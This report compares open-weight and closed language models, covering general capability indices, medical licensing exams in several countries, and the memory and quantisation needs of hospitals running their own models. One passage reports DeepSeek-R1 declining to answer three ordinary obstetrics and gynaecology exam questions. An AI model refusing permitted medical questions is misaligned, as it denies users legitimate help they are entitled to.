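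Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is close to that of Llama 3.1 405B more than two years earlier, though both open and closed models improved a great deal in between.

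On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 about 93 days before that date. Kimi's lag had grown by 29 days since its release only because that much time had passed.

Other analysts see a downward trend. On yaroslavvb's chart, which uses Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. But DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, less than a month after V3, and R1 was only about four months behind. A trend line that starts from V3 therefore slopes down much more steeply than one that starts from R1.

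Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag differently, using the length of the tasks a model can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and closed models' maximum task length doubled every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Mozilla also found that open models' maximum task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

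An earlier forecast shows why such extrapolations need caution. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take the result seriously. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

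### Public tests and private ones

The LessWrong analysis that measures lag at a series of score thresholds covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings. Nine of the benchmarks have public questions and eight have private ones. In 2026 open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

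The most likely reason for the difference is that some open developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Closed developers can do the same, so the finding suggests only that open developers do it more or gain more from it. Epoch AI cites this as another reason to think its four-month figure is too low.

Other explanations are possible. The private benchmarks test different skills from the public ones, and all three that measure reasoning are private. Some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there could lower the scores. Some "private" tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have made closed models look further ahead than they were. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the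 decisions about which crossings to count, although the analysts overruled it in several cases. The difference of about four months is imprecise because it rests on 110 data points and many such judgements.

MedQA is also public, so if the pattern holds in medicine, open models should look closest to closed ones on tests like it. Only direct tests for contamination can establish whether training on MedQA questions has raised open models' scores.

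### Why the lag might last

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026) tries to explain why open models neither catch up with closed ones nor fall further behind. Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates, but he thinks claims that the gap is closing are exaggerated. Every four to six months, he writes, a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, and each time it turns out to be about six months, as before.

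Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is part of the explanation. An open developer that distils from the best closed model will tend to stay close behind it, but has to wait for that model to come out. Meanwhile, the closed developers are working on the next one, with far more computing power, purchased data and user feedback.

Lambert is puzzled that those resources have not produced a growing lead. One suggestion is that each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large advantage in resources produces only a modest advantage in performance. Distillation may also be becoming less useful, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert expects open models to typically lag by six to nine months, unless their developers find something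 like a hundredfold cut in the cost of training.

The six-month figure is Lambert's judgement, and Lambert distrusts the averaged indices that others use to calculate the lag. The figure still matches Epoch AI's stricter estimate. The view also assumes that closed models can keep improving their scores. On general tests they can, because researchers keep writing harder ones. A licensing exam has a fixed syllabus and a maximum score, so open models can eventually catch up there even if they never do elsewhere.

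### Dated scores on MedQA

The company Vals AI ran one MedQA test on 95 models, so lags can be calculated for a medical exam. Only 13 models on its leaderboard scored above 95%. Twelve were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other was Alibaba's hosted Qwen 3.5 Plus. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) still stopped taking new models in April 2026, on the grounds that almost all recent ones scored over 95%. A Stanford database entry, AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, also marks its version of the test as saturated.

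The table combines the leaderboard's scores with release dates from Epoch AI.

| Score passed | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | GPT-4o, 88.2%, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 88.2%, July 2024 | 2.3 months |
| 90% | o1-preview, 93.0%, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 90.8%, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 94% | o1, 96.5%, December 2024 | Kimi K2.5, 94.4%, January 2026 | 13.3 months |

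Each row has a caveat. The first row measures the lag from GPT-4o's original release, but Vals AI tested a version from August 2024, two weeks after Llama 3.1 405B came out. If only the tested version counts, the open model came first. However, GPT-4 had already scored 86.1% in another test in 2023. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would lengthen the lag to about 16 months.

In the second row, xAI's closed Grok 2 might have been the first model to pass 90%. It scored 92.3%, but xAI released one version in August 2024 and another in December, and the leaderboard does not distinguish them. The choice of threshold affects the lag more. R1 only just passed 90%, and no open-weight model passed 91% until OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so the lag at 91% is nearly eleven months.

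The third row is similarly uncertain. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 93.9% in December 2025, eight weeks before Kimi K2.5, and missed the threshold by less than a tenth of a point. Sampling error on 2,000 questions is about one point either way at this level. Near the top of a saturated test, differences within that error can change the measured lag by months.

The lag in the table grows from two months to thirteen, but open models were slowly getting closer to the top closed score. Closed models had stopped improving on this test, and o1 was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, sixteen months after its release. When o1 came out, the best open-weight score on the leaderboard was Llama 3.1 405B's 88.2%, which was 8.3 points lower than o1's, with 3.4 times as many errors. Kimi K2.5 reduced the gap to 2.2 points and 1.6 times as many errors. When the top score isn't changing, the gap in scores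 is a better guide than the lag to how far behind open models are.

Vals AI's scores are also hard to compare with those from the standard MedQA test. The company drew 2,000 questions at random from the whole dataset. The official test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 came from the parts that developers are allowed to use for training. The company also created versions of each question with racial stereotypes added, to see whether they changed the answers.

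Some models scored about the same here as in other tests. GPT-5 scored 96.3% here and 96.2% in the New York University study. Llama 4 Maverick, however, scored 43.3% here and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The likely cause is a fault in running the model or reading its answers, since medical knowledge cannot explain a difference of that size. Vals AI reports that another model, Command R+, occasionally left out the letter of its chosen option.

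### A medical test with room left

Once models saturate a test, comparing them requires a harder one. For this reason, SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, divides its comparison of open and closed models into eras and uses different benchmarks for each. In medicine, the broadest candidate for a harder test is *Medmarks*, which the company Sophont and the research community MedARC published in May 2026. It has 30 benchmarks and results for 61 models, some of them run at several settings.

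Nineteen of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They include MedQA, MedMCQA, and tests of medical calculation, diagnosis coding and answering questions about long patient records. The average model scored 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. The remaining benchmarks are open-ended tasks, such as replying to a patient or working out a diagnosis from a case report, and other language models grade the answers.

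The Medmarks researchers rank models by a weighted average win rate, which compares each model with the others across the benchmarks. A difference of 0.04 in this rate does not mean four more correct answers per hundred questions.

| Model | Weights | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.634 | Not tested |
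| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| GLM 4.7 | Open | 0.620 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Open | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 | Open | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss 120B, high effort | Open | 0.587 | 0.551 |

Closed models took the first five places on the checkable tasks. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 0.043 behind Gemini 3 Pro but almost level with GPT-5.2. The closed models' lead was larger on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 beat Baichuan M3, a medically specialised model, by 0.071. But three of the open models in the table beat both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on those tasks. The grading may have favoured OpenAI, whose models took three of the top four places, because GPT-5 mini was one of the two judges for most of these tasks. The researchers paired it with a judge from another company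 to limit that kind of bias.

Release dates give a rough estimate of the lag. GLM 4.7 was released on 22 December 2025 and ranked below Grok 4 on the checkable tasks. Grok 4 was released on 9 July, so GLM 4.7 was at least five and a half months behind. This lag is longer than most of Raschka's and close to Epoch AI's stricter average.

The researchers ran the open models on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Their ranking may overstate the gap at the frontier because it has no DeepSeek or Kimi models, which came closest to the closed leaders elsewhere. But it may also understate the gap, because they ran several closed models below full strength. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had only medium reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not write out any reasoning before its answers.

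The open models also generated more text to reach their scores. GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 tokens (fragments of words) per question, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, an earlier release with 20 benchmarks, reports that Qwen3 235B needed five to six times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for similar accuracy.

Extra tokens take computing time, which adds to the cost. At $2 an hour for each chip, running GLM 4.7 on the checkable tasks cost $937, and it cost more per question than the cheapest leading closed models. There were exceptions among both closed and open models. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other closed models, while gpt-oss 120B at high effort cost only $78 for the whole set. Another open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a low cost per correct answer in Nananukul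 and Kejriwal's later test.

### Whether general indices apply to medicine

Sceptics can object that most of these lags come from indices that heavily weight coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own). A model could fall months behind on such work without knowing any less about medicine. Dborin notes that a large share of the models' total improvement was in coding.

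o1's scores support the objection. On Epoch AI's general index, o1 scores 142.8, more than 13 points below GPT-5.4. On Vals AI's MedQA test, o1 scored 96.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.1%. The fifteen months of progress between the two models are clear on the index but made no visible difference on the exam. Saturation may be part of the reason, but GPT-5.2 had room to do better and scored 94.1%, slightly less than the older and smaller o3-mini.

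The lag also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry found a longer lag for hacking than Epoch AI found for general ability, though both used the same kind of index. The lag in medicine may not match the average either.

Open models could well lag further behind in medicine than they do on average. Lambert expects them to stay closest to closed models in coding, where developers can train on a huge stock of public code and check automatically whether a program works. Medical exam questions can also be checked automatically, but hospital records are mostly confidential. If closed developers can buy medical data that open developers cannot, an index weighted towards coding would understate the lag in medicine.

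The Medmarks result is the best direct evidence of the lag in medicine, and its estimate of at least five and a half months suggests that the general estimates are roughly right for this field. But it is a single comparison from the end of 2025 and rests on a difference of 0.014 between the win rates of Grok 4 and GLM 4.7.

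## The view that the models a hospital can run are still well behind

The open-weight models that have caught up with closed ones need a large server, so a hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house may have to use a much smaller model. On this view, the gap that matters is between closed models and the models that fit on affordable hardware, and it is still wide.

Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that US hospitals generally have to keep health information under their own control to comply with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, so an on-premises system is often the only kind they can use. They expect small models to help rural and community hospitals most, because those have the least money and the least access to specialists. But Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe HIPAA as ruling out cloud AI services "without proper safeguards" in *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 open-weight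 models, so some hospitals may be able to use a closed model under a suitable agreement.

### How much memory a model needs

DeepSeek V4 Pro, like many large models, is divided into blocks called experts, and each word passes through only a few of them. The parameters used for each word, called active parameters, number 49 billion according to DeepSeek's model card and largely determine how much calculation the word takes. The computer still needs enough memory for all 1.6 trillion parameters, because the next word may use different experts.

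The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers often release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can round the weights to 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte), which is called quantisation. At one byte each, DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes. A 27-billion-parameter model at half a byte each needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card.

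The table applies this formula to eight of the open-weight models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, next to their scores.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | MedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 284 GB | 142 GB | 94.0% | 88.4% |
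| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 117 GB | 59 GB | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 35 GB | 18 GB | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 27 GB | 14 GB | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 21 GB | 11 GB | 85.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 9 GB | 5 GB | 91.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 67.5% | 57.4% |

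The DeepSeek V4 Pro download is about 865 GB. It is smaller than 1.6 terabytes because the experts' parameters are stored at 4 bits each and the others at 8, according to NVIDIA's software catalogue. NVIDIA's deployment guide describes running the model on eight H200 data-centre chips. Bi and colleagues used servers with eight of the older H100 chips. Each server has 640 GB of chip memory in total, which is too little for V4 Pro but easily enough for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

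The formula gives a minimum, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B used 148 GB at 16 bits, close to the 140 GB the formula gives. At 4 bits it used 54 GB, compared with 35 GB from the formula, probably because quantisation doesn't shrink the working memory and leaves some parts of the model at higher precision.

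### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's six pairs, the larger models led by an average of 8.7 points. The lead was 8.8 points on MedQA, 10.8 on MedMCQA and 13.4 on MedBullets, but only 1.3 on PubMedQA. The table shows the overall lead for each pair and, at the bottom, the two open-weight models that the researchers added.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model's lead |
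|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 10.9 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 | 10.4 |
| Google | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus (closed) | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | 0.0 |
| OpenAI, open only | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 6.1 |
| Alibaba, open only | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.4 |

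"Smaller" here means smaller than the developer's other model, not necessarily small enough for a hospital to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash counts as smaller despite its 284 billion parameters, while MedGemma 27B counts as larger even though it fits on a single graphics card. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that V4 Flash is a faster version of V4 Pro rather than a substantially smaller model. Without the DeepSeek pair, the average lead rises to 10.4 points.

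When the researchers replaced the two closed models with the open-weight ones in the bottom rows, the average lead across the six pairs fell from 8.7 to 7.2 points. The 7.2 figure may be slightly low, because Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode and Qwen 3.5 35B did not. With reasoning off for both, the 35B model led by 4.3 points, which would bring the average to 7.7.

Age also affects some of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B is nine months older than Llama 4 Maverick, so the 18.7-point difference between them reflects progress as well as size. The Mistral, Google and GPT-OSS pairs isolate size best, because the two models in each pair have open weights, came out in the same month and differ at least fivefold in total size. The larger models lead by 10.4, 6.6 and 6.1 points, an average of 7.7. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that size alone adds several points.

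Qwen 3.5 9B, which a hospital can run, is only 2.8 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the best closed models, on MedQA, though it makes 1.5 times as many mistakes. On MedBullets, it is 11.9 points behind and makes 2.1 times as many mistakes (69 against 33). MedGemma 27B, which a hospital can also run, is 6.6 points behind Luna on MedBullets. MedQA is so close to saturation that it hides much of the difference between small and large models.

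*Medmarks* shows the same pattern across 19 sets of medical questions and tasks. The average win rate was 0.373 for the smallest class of open models, 0.455 for small ones, 0.502 for medium ones, 0.546 for large ones and 0.645 for closed models. The gap between the last two figures probably overstates the advantage of closed models, because the researchers tested mostly recent flagships from closed developers but a much wider mix of open models. Some of the smaller models did well for their size. Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, had a win rate of 0.483, higher than the average for the class above it.

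The advantage of size also varies by task. On an easy set of questions about medical codes and concepts, the large models averaged 94.5% and the smallest 41.4%. The gap was smaller on the expert-level MedXpertQA, where they averaged about 29% and 15%, but only because both groups did badly.

### Small models on Spain's residency exam

In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory, which they consider realistic hardware for a hospital. The models answered 1,552 Spanish-language questions from the 2018 to 2025 MIR exams.

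| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Correct answers with an unsound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 97% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.8% | 99% | 13% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.5% | 94% | 15% |

These are good exam results. The researchers used published results for two of the exams to convert the scores into national ranks, and the three larger models placed between about 600th and 3,000th. A candidate with one of those ranks could still have chosen almost any specialty. Qwen3-8B would have ranked around 6,200th on one exam and 4,800th on the other. These ranks are rough, since sampling error on one exam can move a model by a thousand places or more.

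The models probably didn't get these scores by memorising the questions. Candidates sat the 2025 exam in January 2026, after all four models had been released, and every model did at least as well on it as on the older exams.

The models were badly overconfident. The researchers measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, and Gemma's averaged 99% even though it got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. Confidence was still somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the three larger models were more confident in the right one about 80% of the time.

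The MIR gives three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for a blank. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than leaving a blank whenever *p* is above 25%. Even in the tenth of answers where each model was least confident, 30% to 45% were right, so leaving questions blank would not have helped the models' scores. In a clinic, a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer, so a model would need much higher confidence before answering, and overconfidence would matter more.

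For the last column of the table, the researchers used 108 questions on which physicians had published comments about the individual options. Each model had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared those reasons with the physicians' comments. In 13% to 38% of the correct answers, the models dismissed at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. In one case MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingers, but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis by claiming that it doesn't usually cause clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The models were about as confident in correct answers with unsound reasons as in those with sound ones.

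The percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 60 to 79 correct answers per model and no physician checked the grading. The grader also marked some sound reasons as wrong when options were negatively worded, so the true rates may be lower.

The study is weak evidence about the gap because it included no closed models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, which probably lowered those models' scores. Closed models can also give flawed reasons for correct answers. In earlier research that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite, GPT-4V, a closed OpenAI model, did so for more than a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly.

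### A laptop against GPT-4 Turbo

A more favourable result for small models comes from Taiwan's board exam for lung specialists. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating On-Device Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS as Practical Alternatives*, ran GPT-OSS-20B and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. They tested the models on 1,200 questions, mostly in languages other than English, from the 2013 to 2024 exams and compared them with the closed GPT-4 Turbo.

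GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4 Turbo did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On the 1,156 questions without images, across all years combined, GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.4% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 66.2%. Gemma 3 27B scored 56.0%, although it has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, and the smallest Gemma model did about as well as guessing.

The main problem is that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, 21 months before it released GPT-OSS-20B in August 2025. The result shows that a model on a laptop can match an older leading closed model, but not that it can match current ones. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, GPT-OSS-20B was 9.3 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna on MedQA and 16.8 points behind on MedBullets, although Luna is eleven months newer.

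The laptop was also slow. GPT-OSS-20B took about a minute per question and Gemma 3 27B took almost a minute and a half, compared with a third of a second for Gemma 3 4B. Its graphics card had only 8 GB of memory, so the larger models probably had to keep some of their weights in the laptop's slower main memory. A minute may be acceptable for a single difficult case, but not for a service that many doctors use at once.

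### What lower precision costs

Running a model at 4 bits greatly reduces its memory use and usually lowers its accuracy on exam questions only slightly. In *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025), Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 64.8% on MedQA at full precision, 64.0% at 8 bits and 62.8% at 4 bits. Its memory use fell from 28.7 GB to 16.3 GB and then 10.9 GB, but its average response time rose from 0.25 seconds at full precision to 0.39 seconds at 4 bits.

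*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quantizing them to 8 bits changed none of their MedQA scores by more than 0.3 points. Quantizing to 4 bits changed four of the five scores by less than a point, but Med42-8B fell from 61.0% to 56.9%. *Medmarks* also found no harm at 8 bits and a small but consistent loss at 4 bits.

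Twagirayezu and Mitra emphasise a much larger loss on MedMCQA, where BioMistral-7B's score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% at 4 bits, a relative drop of 19.7%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.8% on their MedMCQA questions at 16 bits, but 58.4% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The most likely explanation is a fault in the prompts or the marking, so these MedMCQA results are poor evidence of how much quantisation lowers accuracy.

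Quantisation can occasionally lower a model's score sharply. In the Finnish study, which used questions about patient records rather than exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Since the model did well at 4 bits, the 8-bit failure must come from the particular method or software rather than the loss of precision. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version it plans to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal's scores come from online services, and a hospital's own 4-bit copy could score a few points lower.

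Even so, a larger model at low precision probably makes better use of limited memory. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits uses less memory than an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and the point or two typically lost to lower precision is smaller than the usual advantage of a larger model.

### How quickly small models improve

Defenders of small models can reply that these models are improving quickly. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scores almost 6 points higher than GPT-4 did in 2023 and 24.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size. That 24.4-point gap is larger than the gap between any smaller model and its larger counterpart in the study, so choosing the right small model matters more than size alone.

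Release dates give an estimate of the lag. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 93.0% on Vals AI's version of MedQA. MedGemma 27B, which fits on one graphics card, came out about eight months later and scored 92.0%. Qwen 3.5 9B came out about eighteen months after o1-preview and scored 91.9%. The scores come from different versions of the test, so the lags are approximate, but both are longer than the four to six months Epoch AI estimates for the best open models in general.

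Qwen 3.5 9B also needed more text to reach its score, about 5,700 tokens per question including the prompt, compared with about 1,600 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a hospital's own hardware, the extra text means a longer wait for each answer.

Bi and colleagues found some evidence that size is becoming less important, though 99.9% of their questions are in Chinese. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 76.0% across 93 sets of questions. Two smaller models released under the same name, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, averaged 76.1% and 79.0%. But the researchers cut off every response at 2,048 tokens and marked unfinished answers as wrong, which may have lowered the largest model's score. On their small set of USMLE questions, the full R1 scored 97.0% and the two smaller models scored 69.5% and 77.3%. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, scored 95.5%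 on the same set, so a small model can come close to a very large one on US questions.

How close a hospital's own model can get to the best closed models therefore depends on its budget. With a single graphics card, the best options in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test are about three points behind the closed leaders on MedQA and seven or more behind on MedBullets. With an eight-chip server, a hospital could run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is within a point of the closed leaders on both. Renting such a server all year would cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour per chip, the price used in *Medmarks*. A large teaching hospital might be able to afford that, but the rural and community hospitals that would benefit most from having their own model probably could not.

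## National exams in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages

On national exams in languages other than English, which type of model leads, and by how much, depends on the language. Open-weight models have beaten OpenAI's models on China's licensing exam since early 2025, but the best closed models were roughly 7 to 11 points ahead on recent exams in Portuguese and Polish.

### A 20-point lead on China's 2021 exam

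China's licensing exam, the CNMLE, has 600 questions with five options each, and candidates need 360 correct answers to pass. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, tested seven models on the 2021 exam. They pasted the questions into each developer's public website, using the same Chinese instructions and the default settings.

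| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | Jan 2025 | 96.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | Baidu | Closed | Apr 2025 | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Open | Dec 2024 | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | Open (probably) | Apr 2025 | 92.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | Closed | Jan 2025 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | May 2024 | 75.3% |
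| o1 pro | OpenAI | Closed | Dec 2024 | 75.0% |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't state which size of Qwen 3 they used, but it was almost certainly an open-weight model. Bi and colleagues list the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, as open-weight, and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, two months after Wang and Zhou's team submitted its revised paper. Baidu published the weights of several ERNIE 4.5 models in mid-2025, but ERNIE 4.5 Turbo was a hosted version, so it counts as closed here.

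All seven models passed, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 percentage points higher than o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days later. R1 made 24 mistakes and o3-mini made 145. R1 declined to answer three questions, all on obstetrics and gynaecology, and the researchers left these out of its score. If they had counted them as wrong, R1 would have scored 95.5%.

The lead may not normally be this large. GPT-4o's 75.3% is unusually low for that model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it scored 84.9% on the Chinese exam. Surprisingly, o1 pro also did no better than GPT-4o, although o1 was well ahead of GPT-4o in the pooled results from licensing exams.

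The OpenAI models missed largely the same questions, which suggests a systematic cause. Of the 150 questions that o1 pro missed, o3-mini also missed 123. These questions were not especially hard for DeepSeek's R1, which correctly answered 92% of the questions that GPT-4o missed and 97% of those that GPT-4o got right. OpenAI's models may have lacked some knowledge that the Chinese exam tests, or something in the set-up may have lowered all three of their scores.

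### The 2024 and 2025 exams

In *Performance stability despite iteration*, a second team, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), found a much smaller lead. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, both in their reasoning modes, on all 600 questions from each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. The two models came out only ten days apart, on 1 and 11 December 2025. The team had already tested R1 and GPT-4o on the 2024 exam in March 2025.

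| Model | Weights | 2024 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 92.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 87.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 91.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 89.3% | 89.3% |

On the 2024 exam, R1 led GPT-4o by 4.8 points, about a quarter of its lead on the 2021 exam. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 led GPT-5.2 by only ten questions, which could easily be luck. On the 2025 exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 32 mistakes and GPT-5.2 made 64, a lead of 5.3 points. The 95% interval for that lead is about 2 to 8 points, even if the two scores are treated as independent.

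More than half of that lead came from one of the exam's four units, which covers the heart, the urinary system, bones and muscles, and hormones. DeepSeek answered 147 of that unit's 150 questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 130. Across the other three units, DeepSeek led by 15 questions out of 450.

Two senior clinicians also rated how dangerous each mistake would be in practice. On the 2025 exam, they rated 15 of DeepSeek's mistakes and 38 of GPT-5.2's as high-risk, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and mismanaged emergencies. The share of mistakes that were high-risk did not differ significantly between the models, so DeepSeek made fewer dangerous mistakes mainly because it made fewer mistakes overall.

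Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the 2025 result, because candidates sat that exam in August 2025, more than a year after DeepSeek-V3.2's stated training cutoff of July 2024. GPT-5.2's cutoff was August 2025, so the 2024 questions were more likely to be in its training data than in DeepSeek's, but it did not score higher on them.

Web searches are a more serious concern. The researchers turned off online search but found that DeepSeek's website could still search for some questions, so they also told the model not to search, and gave GPT-5.2 the same instruction. If DeepSeek searched anyway, it could have found published answers.

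DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI shrank between the two generations of models on the 2024 exam but was larger again on the 2025 exam, so the results don't show a clear trend. The scoping review *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* swaps two of the 2024 scores, giving GPT-4o 92.0% and DeepSeek-R1 87.2%.

The same review also shows that models improved over time. GPT-3.5 typically scored 50% to 55% on the 2017 to 2021 exams and failed them, while Qwen-72B, an early open-weight model from Alibaba, passed with about 70%.

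### Open weights or Chinese training?

Open weights don't seem to explain DeepSeek's lead, because closed Chinese models do about as well. ERNIE 4.5 Turbo was within a point of R1 on the 2021 exam, and other studies have found closed Chinese models level with DeepSeek or slightly ahead. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its models were probably trained on far more Chinese text than OpenAI's, which may explain the lead instead.

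Tang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, tested six models in May 2025 on 198 questions from preparation material for the 2020 to 2022 licensing exams. Each question had a Chinese and an English version, and the overall scores average the two.

| Model | Weights | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Closed | Jan 2025 | 92.0% |
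| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Jan 2025 | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Dec 2024 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Mar 2025 | 88.7% |
| o3 | Closed | Apr 2025 | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 82.8% |

ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro came out two days after R1. It scored one point higher than R1, a difference of about two questions in each language, so the two models were effectively level. The three Chinese models took the top three places even though two of the Western models were newer.

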